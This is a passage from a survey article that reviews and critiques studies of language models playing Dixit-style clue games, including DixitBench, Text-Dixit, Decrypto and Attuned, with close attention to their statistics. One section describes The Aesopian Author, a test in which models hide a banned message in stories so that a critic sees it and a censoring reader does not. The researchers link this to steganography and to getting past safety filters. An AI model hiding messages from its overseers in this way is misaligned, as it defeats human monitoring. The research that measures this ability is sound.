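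Gemini 2.5 Pro managed this with a card that showed a turkey. Its clue was "The family meeting was even more awkward than I remembered." One of the stories involves a Thanksgiving dinner, so the partner could connect the family meeting to Thanksgiving, and Thanksgiving to the turkey. The other two players had never seen the story, so their only hint was an awkward family meeting. In Hendrix and Spronck's terms, this is a two-layer clue, and the story supplies the missing step.

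One good clue could still be luck, so Ahuja and colleagues use the Spark Coefficient to check whether partners understand each other regularly. The coefficient is the average of the two partners' lifts. A player's lift is how much more often their partner guesses the right card from their clues than the other voters do.

Suppose A and B are partners, C and D are their opponents, and each partner gives 20 clues.

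| Storyteller | Partner guesses | C guesses | D guesses | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 11 | 9 | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 |
| B | 13 | 12 | 10 | 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10 |

The coefficient is 0.175, which looks like a modest private understanding but is not conclusive. With this many clues, the coefficient would typically be about 0.1 above or below zero even if all the voters were independent and had an even chance on every clue.

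Random voting gives an average coefficient of zero, although the storyteller still scores two thirds of the time. Obvious and obscure clues also add nothing to the coefficient, because the partner does no better than anyone else. The coefficient therefore can't be higher than the share of clues that achieve partial success. If 60% of a pair's clues are obvious, their coefficient is at most 0.4, even if every other clue works perfectly.

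Ahuja and colleagues found that the stronger models benefited from the shared stories. Their storytelling scores rose, they gave obvious clues less often, or their Spark Coefficients were significantly above zero. Some models gave 30% to 50% fewer obvious clues. If GPT-5 started from its tournament rate of 75%, that reduction would leave about 37% to 52% of its clues obvious.

This is still a poor result given how much help the models had. A storyteller who shares private references with a partner should be able to score almost every time and earn about 11 points in a game of the usual length. In a follow-up with a similar setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5.4 points from storytelling and GPT-5 averaged 4.8.

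Many clues referred to a story but still gave the card away. One failure that Ahuja and colleagues list is Claude Sonnet 4.5's clue "Fred says we're making good time, despite the jellyfish". Knowing who Fred is would help the partner, but if the card has jellyfish on it, players can identify it without knowing. A storyteller has to read its own clue as someone who doesn't know the stories would, and the models often failed to do so.

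A weakness of the design is that the partner is a copy of the storyteller, while the opponents are a different model. Two copies of GPT-5 may understand each other better than Flash understands either of them, even without shared stories. If a partner guessed 90% of the clues and the Flash players 80%, the coefficient would be 0.1 without any private references. Ahuja and colleagues tested the coefficients for significance only in games with shared stories, so a significant result could partly reflect this difference between models. The drop in obvious clues is better evidence that the stories mattered, because it was measured in the same models with and without them. The coefficient would be more convincing if it were also reported for the same pair without stories.

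### When the players don't know that they share the stories

In those games, both partners knew that the other had the stories, which made the stories common ground. Ahuja and colleagues also tested whether models could discover for themselves that they shared stories with another player. They gave the same stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which played with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some games the two knew about each other's stories, and in others their instructions didn't mention that the stories were shared. All players could remember the last three rounds.

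| Model | Told that the stories are shared | Storytelling points per game | Clues that refer to a story | Signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 5.4 | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 6.0 | 83% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 4.8 | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | No | 1.2 | 20% | 10% |

The last column shows how often a model's reasoning gave any sign that it thought another player had the same stories.

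When GPT-5 wasn't told that the stories were shared, it mostly stopped using them and lost three quarters of its storytelling points. Gemini kept using them and scored at least as well as before. GPT-5 had the stories in its prompt and could recognise the references, so the right player understood Gemini's clues even though Gemini showed almost no sign of knowing that another player had the stories.

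Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the stories influenced Gemini's clues without Gemini realising why they were useful. This seems the most likely explanation, because a language model tends to draw on whatever is in its prompt, and ten stories make up a lot of the prompt in a game about short clues. Gemini may also have assumed that everybody knew the stories. Either way, it gave useful clues without working out who would understand them, and would probably have done the same if no other player had read the stories. Ahuja and colleagues don't report the natural check, which is to play games in which only Gemini has the stories. If it still referred to them in about 83% of its clues, inference about another player could not be the cause.

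GPT-5's behaviour is easier to defend than its score suggests. The instructions in the untold games describe the stories as "relatively niche" and warn that the other players might not know them. A player who believes this should avoid referring to the stories, since a reference that nobody understands scores no points. If GPT-5 failed, it did so later, when Gemini started giving clues that matched GPT-5's own stories.

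A player looking for a partner who also had the stories would not have needed many rounds to find one. Suppose GPT-5 starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that Gemini has the stories, that a player who has them refers to them in 83% of clues, and that a player who doesn't have them gives a clue that sounds like a reference 10% of the time. After one such clue from Gemini, GPT-5 should put the chance at 48%. Only 24% of GPT-5's clues succeeded in the main tournament, so a story clue would already have a better chance of succeeding. The starting figures are invented, and real references may be hard to spot, since plenty of clues could mention an awkward family.

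The agents' three-round memory made this harder than necessary. Games in Visual Allusions have four players unless otherwise stated. If these games did too, each storyteller remembered only the rounds in which the other three players gave the clues. It could see one clue from its unknown partner but not the result of its own last clue, so it couldn't try out a reference on one turn and check who had understood it before the next.

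### What reasoning traces can settle

The awareness figures come from the models' reasoning traces, the text that a model produces before it answers. This text may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer, and Ahuja and colleagues point out that OpenAI releases only a summary of GPT-5's reasoning.

The games in which the players knew about each other provide a partial check on the method. It found awareness more than 90% of the time in those games, so it can detect awareness when a model writes about it. But those models had just read about the partner in their instructions and may have been repeating what they read. A model might write less about something it had inferred itself from a clue three rounds earlier.

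These doubts matter less for Gemini because the gap is so wide. If both percentages refer to the same set of clues, at least 78% of its clues used a story without any sign of awareness. GPT-5's figures are too close together to support much, since up to half of its story clues could have come with some awareness. For either model, a change in behaviour would be better evidence than a trace. A player that infers it has a partner should use the stories more after the partner has referred to them, whereas one merely influenced by the prompt should use them about equally often from the first round.

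*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a simpler task whose instructions state exactly who knows what. Two copies of a model each have a profession and must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. For a baker and a chemist, the list might be "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "house".

- If each knows the other's profession, they should meet on "mixture", which suits both.
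- If only the baker knows the other's profession, the baker should choose "molecule", because the chemist has no reason to think of baking.
- If neither knows, both should choose "house", the only word unrelated to either profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost perfectly in the first two situations but struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other 13 models chose the right word together in only 20% to 30% of games, compared with 6% for two players choosing at random. Typically, the player who knew more didn't account for what the other didn't know.

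Rocca and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the reasoning traces. Weaker models often discussed the other player's knowledge but got it wrong, for example by treating something only they knew as shared knowledge. So discussing what the other player knows in a trace doesn't show that a model has represented that knowledge correctly. One weakness of the classification is that Gemini was also the best player and had written the scenarios.

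Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that a newer model could make better use of a partner when the instructions describe one. This task does not show whether the model would notice a partner that the instructions don't mention.

### Games that name the audience

Some party games specify who should understand the clue, so researchers don't have to add an audience to the rules. In Wavelength, a player sees a secret position on a scale, such as 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), and gives a clue to help teammates guess it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a version with no opponents in *On the Same Wavelength?* and found that large models guessed almost as accurately as people. When the target was 70 on the hot–cold scale, one person gave the clue "Early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.

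In Attuned, a stricter game by Ahuja and colleagues, the sender's team has to guess closer than an opposing team that hears the same clue. "Early winter" would be a poor clue because everybody understands it, which gives the opponents an equal chance. Each team consists of two copies of one model and has ten stories of its own.

The main measure, MindRead, is the share of a model's clues for which its own team is closer to the target and within 12.5 of it. All six models scored between 29% and 37%. Ahuja and colleagues interpret this as a low rate of selective communication. They report that senders misjudged how a teammate would understand a clue more often than they failed to find a link to a story.

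A third is low, but it should be compared with what the teams would score without any private understanding. If both teams guessed at random, each would meet the standard about 21% of the time. If both understood every clue equally well and always landed within 12.5, each would meet it about half the time, even with no selective communication. The observed scores lie between these figures, so they don't show that the teams had any private understanding. They don't rule it out either, because a team could have an advantage on clues that were hard for everyone. A more informative measure would be how often the sender's team was closer, counting only the rounds where at least one team landed within 12.5.

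*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a board game with an eavesdropper. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code and gives a hint for each digit. For the code 2-3-4, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and a third player, Eve, both try to guess the code, but Eve doesn't know the keywords. Everyone then learns the code, so Eve can build up a list of past hints for each number. Alice and Bob lose if Bob is wrong twice or Eve is right twice, and win if they survive eight turns.

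Decrypto counts Bob's failures and Eve's successes separately, and both can happen with the same set of hints. In Dixit, a storyteller would score for the equivalent mistake, a clue that a rival understands and a friend doesn't, because the rule requires only that some players, but not all, identify the card. A fixed audience lets an experiment measure whether the right person understood the message.

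In Lupu and colleagues' tests, which used models from 2025 or earlier, people played better than the models. Human pairs won four of ten games against an Eve played by Llama 3.1-70B. When the researchers replayed those games with a model as Bob, the best one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won 17%. The human Alice's hints stayed the same in the replays, so she could not adapt to her new partner.

Two very simple programs, playing together, did better than the language models. Each picks hints from the 16 words closest to a keyword in a fixed table of word similarities. If Alice and Bob use the same table, they communicate very well. With different tables, they can still cooperate on close associations but fail as the hints become more distant. For "fire", the 50th closest word in one table is "oil", which isn't among the closest 1,000 in the other.

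Two agents can thus communicate privately because they are built alike, without either having any idea what the other knows. The identical partners in Visual Allusions raise the same concern. However, when Lupu and colleagues paired language models, copies of one model did not cooperate better than different models, so the effect on the Spark Coefficients may be small.

Lupu and colleagues also asked Alice, after she had given her hints, to predict Eve's guess. On nearly every turn, every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that Eve would guess the code correctly, but she did so about 52% of the time. The models made this prediction even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Reminding them that Eve didn't know the keywords did not help. If Alice expected Eve to succeed, she should also have chosen different hints. The models seem to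 have assumed that Eve knew their keywords, but didn't take this into account when choosing hints.

### Hidden messages

The most developed test with a named audience is The Aesopian Author, a writing game by Ahuja and colleagues. A model writes up to ten stories in an imaginary state that bans one topic and celebrates another. The model succeeds when a critic recognises the banned topic and a state inquisitor sees only the celebrated one. Both readers are Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they differ only in their instructions and the information they have. The inquisitor has a profile of the author and a list of its own past verdicts, while the critic has all the author's earlier stories and can notice recurring symbols.

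GPT-5 did best, averaging 2.2 successes per game. A control author that wrote only propaganda averaged 0.4, so readers sometimes found a hidden message where there was none. GPT-5's successes all came after it switched from stories to texts such as dry official manuals, which the critic took for parody. When the profile described the author as disloyal, GPT-5 never succeeded.

Ahuja and colleagues connect this kind of communication with deception and with steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text. They say a model that can write for one reader and not another might be able to get past safety filters. They think the ability is worth measuring, partly to find out whether such risks exist, but strongly advise against training models to use subtext.

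## Tests of one role at a time

In a full game of Dixit, every player's score depends partly on the other players. Researchers can control for this by holding everything constant except one player's decision, so that every model faces the same task.

Voting is the easiest role to isolate because a vote is either right or wrong, whereas a clue has no single correct answer and someone has to judge it. Kommers and colleagues judge the clues that models write for the study's recorded boards. DixitBench, by Mo and colleagues, tests voting alone. Text-Dixit tests whether a storyteller can predict how confident a partner will be.

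### How DixitBench works

DixitBench uses the 84 illustrations from DixitArena. Each question has a clue and six pictures, one of which is the target, so a random guess is right 16.7% of the time. A question needs only one short reply, so the test takes much less computation than a tournament.

To build the questions, Mo and colleagues had a vision-language model caption every picture, telling it to "describe this artwork implicitly with a single abstract phrase". Another program converted each caption into a list of 384 numbers, so that captions with similar meanings would get similar lists. For each target, they ranked the other 83 pictures by how similar their captions were to the target's, and took five distractors from one part of the ranking.

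| Difficulty | Source of the five distractors | Average similarity to the target's caption |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Random picks from ranks 30 to 80 | 0.17 |
| Medium | Random picks from ranks 10 to 20 | 0.31 |
| Hard | The five most similar captions | 0.41 |

Two captions chosen at random have an average similarity of 0.22, so the easy distractors are close to a random selection.

Each of the 84 pictures is the target once at each of three difficulties, which gives 252 questions. Mo and colleagues point out that the pictures can form more than 400 million sets of six, but more sets would not add new targets. A model that misunderstands one clue may answer all three questions about it incorrectly, so the scores are less precise than they would be with 252 unrelated questions.

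### Results and difficulty

The main results cover the 168 easy and hard questions. The last column comes from a variant in which the model rates each picture separately and the highest-rated picture counts as its vote.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Both, choosing | Both, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70.2% | 56.0% | 63.1% | 54.1% |
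| Gemma3-27B | 63.1% | 61.9% | 62.5% | 54.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 58.3% | 57.1% | 57.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.1% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 20.3% |

All six models were much better than chance at choosing the target. In a separate evaluation with model-written clues, five paid students found the target 71.6% of the time. If the two sets of questions were equally hard, GPT-4o may be about as good as a person at this task.

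The models scored only slightly lower on the hard questions, by an average of 4.8 percentage points, and half of that gap came from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. For three of the models, the gap was a single question out of 84. In three repeat runs each of GPT-4o and Gemma3-27B, the gap was larger, at 6 to 11 points, so the difficulty levels probably have some effect.

Mo and colleagues conclude that caption similarity is a weak guide to difficulty. A single caption covers only one of the many things a picture might suggest. For example, if the target shows a lighthouse and has the caption "A patient vigil", a picture of a dog waiting by a door would be an excellent distractor. But if the dog picture's own caption is "Unanswered love", the two captions may not look very similar, and the picture could end up in the easy set. A person choosing a distractor looks at the picture itself with the clue in mind.

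The target's position made a bigger difference than the difficulty level, with a gap of 17 points between the best and worst positions. The target was in each position for only about 42 questions, so some of the gap could be because some positions happened to get easier questions. Asking each question six times, with the target in a different position each time, would remove this problem.

### Can it replace live voting?

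Mo and colleagues describe DixitBench as a reliable substitute for testing voters in live games. Across models, DixitBench scores and voting accuracy in DixitArena have a correlation of 0.947, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

Most of that comes from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is far behind the others on both tests. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.770. The six remaining models include Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which Mo and colleagues tested later. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.97, so there might be no relationship among the stronger ones.

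The live games also show little variation for DixitBench to predict, since the six stronger models' voting accuracy in DixitArena ranges only from 49% to 54%. The models in the main tournament cast about 252 votes each, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so any of the six could be the best live voter.

The DixitBench scores are not stable enough to rank these models either. GPT-4o beats Gemma3-27B by 13 points in the main results but by only 2.4 points on average in the three repeat runs (75.2% to 72.8%). Gemma3-27B's low scores may come from replies that the software could not read, as the missing answers in another run suggest. Replacing its main score with its average from the repeat runs lowers the correlation among the six stronger models to about 0.5.

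The same instability probably explains why Gemma3-27B scored only 57.7% at a temperature of 0.7 but between 73% and 77% at 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The study's standard setting is 0.7, and Gemma3-27B scored above 70% in all three repeat runs, so a bad run seems more likely than a real drop at that temperature. Mo and colleagues instead take the result to mean that each model has its own best temperature.

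Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that drives the correlation, has a reported score of 39.05% on the easy questions. A single run of 84 questions can't produce that score, since 32 correct answers would be 38.10% and 33 would be 39.29%. The score may be an average of several runs. The discrepancy is unlikely to change the model's ranking, because it is so far behind the others.

The two tests would not be equally hard even if their scores were perfectly correlated. Every model was more accurate on DixitBench, where it chose among six pictures, than in DixitArena, where it chose among three. In a live game, unlike on DixitBench, the storyteller tries to mislead at least one voter, and the other players choose distractors to fit the clue.

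DixitBench is therefore an easy way to identify models that vote poorly. No one has shown that it can distinguish a good voter from a very good one, or predict how often a model will vote correctly in a real game.

### Choosing a picture and rating pictures

Every model did worse when rating the pictures from 0 to 100 than when choosing among them, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did hardly better than guessing.

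This happens even though the rating prompt allows detailed reasoning about each picture and the choosing prompt limits reasoning to 50 words. A model shown all the pictures can compare them directly and find, for example, that two contain a door but only one door is open. A model shown one picture at a time has to apply the same standard in six separate replies, and it may give two pictures the same score. Mo and colleagues do not explain how they handled ties.

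When models give ratings, the average gap between easy and hard questions doubles to nearly 10 points. The similar distractors therefore matter more when a model cannot compare them with the target.

Mo and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to overconfidence. They report that in 42% to 52% of errors, the model had given a wrong picture a rating of at least 70. These percentages appear to be shares of all 168 questions rather than of errors, which would mean that this happened in nearly every error. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and both Gemma models, the reported percentage is exactly the model's error rate over all questions. For GPT-4o, it corresponds to 71 of its 72 errors.

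However, a model can rate a wrong picture highly without being overconfident. The model is prompted to rate how well the picture matches the clue, and a good distractor does match it. A player could sensibly give two cards 85 and still think only one is the storyteller's.

The same problem affects their measure of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Mo and colleagues calculate confidence by converting the ratings into probabilities with a softmax, a formula in which the odds between two pictures depend on the difference between their ratings. Suppose a model gives the two best pictures 85 and 80. On the original scale, the formula makes the first picture about 148 times as likely as the second. If the ratings are first divided by 100, the first is only 1.05 times as likely. Mo and colleagues do not say which scale they used, so readers can infer little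 about how sure the models were from the calibration errors of 0.17 to 0.31.

Weak ratings could be a bigger problem for storytellers than for voters, who can compare all the cards on the table. A storyteller has to judge how well a clue fits its card before the distractors appear, which is closer to rating a picture on its own. Nobody has checked whether the models that rate pictures well also give better clues.

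### Clues written by a model

The clues in DixitBench appear to be the captions that a model wrote for the pictures. Mo and colleagues asked for captions in the style of Dixit and describe no other source of clues, although they say they used the captions only to select distractors.

If so, the right answer to each question is the picture that one model associated with the phrase. A voter could do well by making the same associations as that model. This helps in Dixit when the storyteller makes similar associations, but it may not help with other storytellers.

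Mo and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the captions. If it was GPT-4o or a close relative, GPT-4o's lead could partly come from recognising phrasing similar to its own. GPT-4o correctly answered 80.5% of questions about metaphorical pictures and 63.4% of those about literal ones. Mo and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of skill at abstract reasoning, but it could also mean that GPT-4o tends to use metaphors similar to those of the model that wrote the captions.

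The 17-point difference may even be due to chance, since only 31 of the pictures are literal. Its margin of error is about 12 points if all the answers are independent, but about 20 if GPT-4o's three answers about each target always agree.

People rated a sample of 30 questions on how well the captions fitted the pictures, how plausible the distractors were and whether the difficulty levels made sense. Mo and colleagues report agreement above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. This measures how closely the raters agreed with each other, not how good they thought the questions were.

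A better version of the test would have several models and several people write clues for the same pictures, and would report each voter's accuracy separately for each clue writer. This would show whether any model did unusually well on its own clues.

### Text-Dixit

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) introduced Text-Dixit as one of four games for testing language models in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, the first release of the study they later corrected. They designed Text-Dixit to measure how well a model can judge what another player knows or believes.

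In the game, two players see written descriptions of six surreal scenes instead of pictures, and only the storyteller knows which scene is the target. In the printed example, the target is a grandfather clock melting over a park bench while chess pieces march towards a door made of water. The other scenes include a library of flying books and a city reflected in a teacup.

A round has three steps:

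1. The storyteller makes a clue by choosing two to four words from a word bank.
2. The storyteller predicts how confident the partner will be, from 0 to 100.
3. The partner, called the guesser, chooses a scene and reports a confidence level.

The guesser gets 2 points for choosing the right scene. The storyteller gets 1 point if it predicts the guesser's reported confidence to within 10 points. The players swap roles after each round, and a game lasts four rounds.

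The word bank makes the storyteller's choice much simpler. The example bank has 15 words, which allow 1,925 clues if word order doesn't matter. A program could try all of them, whereas the storyteller in ordinary Dixit can use any phrase.

### Predicting an average or a crowded range

Pechon-Elkins and Chun evaluate the storyteller's predictions in two ways. During the game, a prediction earns a point if it falls within the 10-point band. In their analysis, they use a score based on squared error:

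score = 100 × (1 − ((prediction − confidence) / 100)²)

These two measures can favour different predictions. Suppose the storyteller in the example gives the clue "time, march" and thinks the guesser is equally likely to report a confidence of 20, 30, 80, 90 or 95. The guesser would report one of the low numbers if it missed the connection with the chess pieces, and one of the high numbers if it spotted it.

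| Prediction | Average squared-error score | Chance of earning the point |
|---|---|---|
| 63, the average | 90.0 | 0% |
| 85 | 85.2 | 60% |

Predicting 63, the average of the five numbers, gives the best squared-error score. But it never earns the point, because the guesser never reports a number between 53 and 73. A prediction of 85 earns the point for any report from 75 to 95, which includes three of the five possible reports.

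This is an example of a general result. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains that squared error rewards a forecaster for giving the mean, while a band of fixed width rewards giving the midpoint of the interval of that width most likely to contain the outcome. These two values are the same when the possible outcomes are spread symmetrically around a single peak, but confidence in a riddle may well have two peaks, since people often either get it or don't.

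Gneiting argues that forecasters need to know the scoring rule in advance or be asked for a specific quantity, such as the mean. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who knew how the price was generated predicted the true mean each day. A "pessimist" who always predicted nearly zero still had a slightly lower average absolute error, because predicting the median minimizes expected absolute error and the median was well below the mean. According to the printed prompt in Text-Dixit, the storyteller's score depends on predicting the partner's confidence accurately. The prompt doesn't mention the band, so a storyteller could sensibly predict the average and still appear to understand its partner poorly.

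The squared-error score also penalizes errors very lightly. A prediction that is off by 30 points still scores 91 out of 100. If the guesser's confidence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a storyteller that ignores the clue and always predicts 50 scores about 92 on average.

### What Text-Dixit leaves out

Text-Dixit isolates part of the storyteller's job, which Kunda and Rabkina divided into finding phrases and predicting the votes each would attract. Its word bank largely removes the first task, and its confidence prediction is a version of the second.

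This version of the test is not quite right, because it rewards the storyteller for predicting the guesser's confidence, while a Dixit storyteller needs to know how likely the voter is to be right. A guesser might report 90% confidence and be right only half the time, and the storyteller would still earn its point for predicting 90. The two predictions are equivalent only if the guesser is well calibrated.

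A bigger omission is that the storyteller doesn't have to mislead anyone. An obvious clue may be the safest choice in Text-Dixit, whereas in Dixit it earns the storyteller no points. With "clock, chess", the guesser will almost certainly choose the right scene and report a confidence close to 100, which is easy to predict. The guesser gets 2 points and the storyteller gets 1. A model could get this score every time even if it couldn't write a partly ambiguous clue.

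The incentives change again if the storyteller is trying to beat its partner. After a useless clue, the guesser has a one-in-six chance of being right and earns a third of a point on average, while the storyteller can still earn a point by predicting low confidence. The storyteller should therefore give the clearest clue it can if it is trying to help and the worst if it is trying to win, and it has no reason to aim for the middle in either case. This matters because Pechon-Elkins and Chun rate the models by who wins each game.

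Their ratings also combine skill at prediction with skill at guessing. Each player is the guesser twice and the storyteller twice, so up to 4 of its 6 possible points come from guessing. A model that is good at finding the scene could get a high rating even if it is bad at predicting its partner's confidence.

Assigning the storyteller a target could bring back the central difficulty of Dixit. For example, the researcher could ask for a clue that makes the guesser right about half the time, then check it by showing it to many guessers. This would test whether a model can control how clear a clue is as well as predict its effect.

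### The correction

In the corrected version of their study, Pechon-Elkins and Chun disclose several problems with Text-Dixit. Most seriously, some models used up their token limit on hidden reasoning, so the software recorded fixed moves instead of their answers.

| Model | Valid moves in Text-Dixit |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76% |
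| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14% |

Kimi K2 Thinking usually returned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies were cut short, and the software replaced most of its moves with constants. Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed both models from the Text-Dixit ratings because fewer than half of their moves were valid.

The game also gave players false information about the points. When a prediction was close enough, the players received a message that both had earned a point, but only the storyteller had. A guesser who believed the message had a reason to report the number the storyteller had probably predicted, even if it differed from the guesser's real confidence. Two models could then match by settling on a common answer, such as 90. The guesser had no reason to be honest in any case, because its points did not depend on the confidence it reported.

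The correction also changes the description of the scoring. The first release described only the squared-error score and gave the guesser's expected confidence as the storyteller's best prediction. The corrected version states that the game used the 10-point band, for which the best prediction can be different.

### Which results survive

The first release had reported that models with high ratings in Text-Dixit seemed to have low ratings in Strategic Claim, a bluffing game. The correlation was −0.95 across seven models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun interpreted this as a conflict between empathic and adversarial reasoning.

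They have withdrawn that claim. Only four models have enough valid moves in both games, and the correlation between their corrected ratings is −0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to 0.85. With four models, even a perfect rank correlation would arise by chance 8% of the time, which is too often to meet the usual standard of statistical significance.

The fixed moves had also distorted the ratings of models that answered properly, because their opponents' moves were not always real. With the original records, the same four models show a correlation of −0.98. The correlation weakens to −0.36 only when the ratings leave out games with too many invalid moves.

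The Text-Dixit ratings that remain put GPT-5-mini far ahead.

| Model | Corrected rating | Rating from the original records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2002 | 1679 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1415 | 1466 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1398 | 1399 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1355 | 1418 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1329 | 1412 |

The ratings use the same kind of scale as in chess, so GPT-5-mini's lead of 587 points over Gemini 2.0 Flash means it should win about 97% of their games. The other four models are within 86 points of each other, too close to rank with any confidence, since the typical uncertainty in a rating is about 40 points.

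GPT-5-mini's lead is probably real, but the correction, which removes games with many empty moves, may exaggerate it. Nearly a quarter of the model's moves were empty because its reasoning ran past the limit. This seems most likely to happen in difficult rounds, so its remaining games could be easier than its opponents' games. A rerun with a higher limit would settle whether the correction inflates the lead.

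It is also unclear what GPT-5-mini is better at. It is the only model designed for extended reasoning that remains in the table, and the rating combines finding the right scene with predicting confidence. Among the five models with valid ratings in both games, Text-Dixit ratings have a correlation of 0.89 with ratings in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game about cooperation and trust. Pechon-Elkins and Chun note that general ability could produce this pattern, although five models are too few to establish it. Reporting the storyteller's prediction errors separately from the guesser's accuracy would show much more clearly what GPT-5-mini does better.

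## Clues by people and clues by models compared

Most of the results so far come from models judging other models. People might be puzzled by a clue that three models solve easily, or recognize a film reference that the models miss. Studies with human players, voters and raters are therefore an important check, but they are few and mostly small.

### Three games against GPT-4o mini

Balepur and colleagues played three full games themselves against GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

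| Player | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Average points | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 31 | 31 | 29 | 30.3 | 1.33 |
| Player 2 | 28 | 19 | 30 | 25.7 | 2.33 |
| Player 3 | 24 | 23 | 14 | 20.3 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 22 | 21 | 22.0 | 3.33 |

The model averaged more points than Player 3, but only because Player 3 did very badly in the third game. Player 3 finished one point ahead of the model in each of the other two games, and the model had the worst average position of any player. Balepur and colleagues nevertheless speculate that models could match or even surpass people.

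Three games are also very little evidence about storytelling. Four players score a combined 6 to 10 points per round, so the totals imply 31 to 47 rounds altogether, with GPT-4o mini as storyteller in only about 8 to 12. The other players were colleagues running their own experiment, whereas Kunda and Rabkina wanted strangers who did not know which player was the machine. Among colleagues, a shared joke that the model misses is an ideal clue, because two of the three voters will understand it and the third won't.

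One of the model's clues was "A chef of creativity, mixing flavors from the past". Player 1 found the model's card, while Players 2 and 3 both voted for Player 1's distractor. Balepur and colleagues describe the clue as a caption that fooled two of the three people. The model scored 3 points, but Player 1 scored 5. Player 1's distractor probably misled the others as much as the clue did.

GPT-4o mini voted for the same card as each of the three people 53%, 47% and 56% of the time. The three pairs of people agreed 61%, 53% and 35% of the time, so the model agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. Two random voters would agree 22% of the time. Each pair voted together in only about 16 to 24 rounds, so each percentage has a margin of error of at least 20 points.

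People and models differed more clearly in their clues than in their votes. People's clues averaged 3.57 tokens, and models' clues averaged 11.02. The models tended to describe the picture ("Child reaching for the moon"), while the people often named something it reminded them of ("Rapunzel", "Marceline from Adventure Time"). Some of this difference may come from the instructions, which asked the models for a sentence or phrase that describes the image.

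Balepur and colleagues also compared the clues using CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how closely a caption matches a picture. The models' clues scored higher than people's, which fits the impression that the models' clues were more literal. A lower score does not necessarily mean a better clue, since a random phrase would score lowest.

### Student ratings of model clues

Mo and colleagues paid five students to rate model-written clues from 1 to 5 for clarity and for creativity. The students also tried to find the target, and succeeded 71.6% of the time. The best model in this evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded 70.2% of the time. Each model's percentage is based on 252 answers and has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the difference between Gemini and the students is too small to show that either was better.

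Players in the archive found the target much less often, 53% of the time with four cards on the table and 40% with six, according to Hendrix and Spronck. People may find models' clues easier than other people's, but the difference could also come from the different pictures and distractors, or from the fact that nobody in the student evaluation was trying to win a game.

The procedure is also slightly unclear. Mo and colleagues list the target picture among the things they showed the student raters, who then had to identify it. The students presumably voted before seeing the answer, since they were wrong 28% of the time.

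The clarity score that Mo and colleagues report is really a measure of balance. They calculate it in three steps:

1. A rating of 3 becomes 1, a rating of 2 or 4 becomes 0.5, and a rating of 1 or 5 becomes 0.
2. The clue gets the median of these values.
3. They multiply the median by the share of raters who did not give a 1 or a 5.

Suppose the five students rate a clue 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The converted values are 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, with a median of 0.5. One rater in five gave an extreme rating, so the clue scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Gemma3-27B, the best model, averages about the same.

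| Model | Clarity index | Creativity | Storyteller success in DixitArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.387 | 0.536 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.310 | 0.488 | 31% |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.295 | 0.574 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.484 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.188 | 0.243 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.104 | 0.212 | 14% |

The clarity index ranks the six models in the same order as their success as storytellers, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. This is evidence that the DixitArena ranking reflects something people can also see in the clues, and not just a quirk of model voters. Creativity predicts that success slightly less well, because Gemma3-12B scored highest on it but came third as a storyteller.

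However, the index has a serious flaw as a measure of individual clues. Suppose three raters know the Monty Hall puzzle and give the clue "Monty Hall" a 5, while two have never heard of it and give it a 1. Both ratings convert to 0, so the clue scores 0. But in a game, the clue would divide those five people and earn the storyteller 3 points. The index is high for clues that everyone finds moderately clear, and zero for a clue that some people understand perfectly and others don't understand at all.

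Mo and colleagues did not have the students rate any clues by people, so there is no human score to compare with 0.387.

### New clues for old boards

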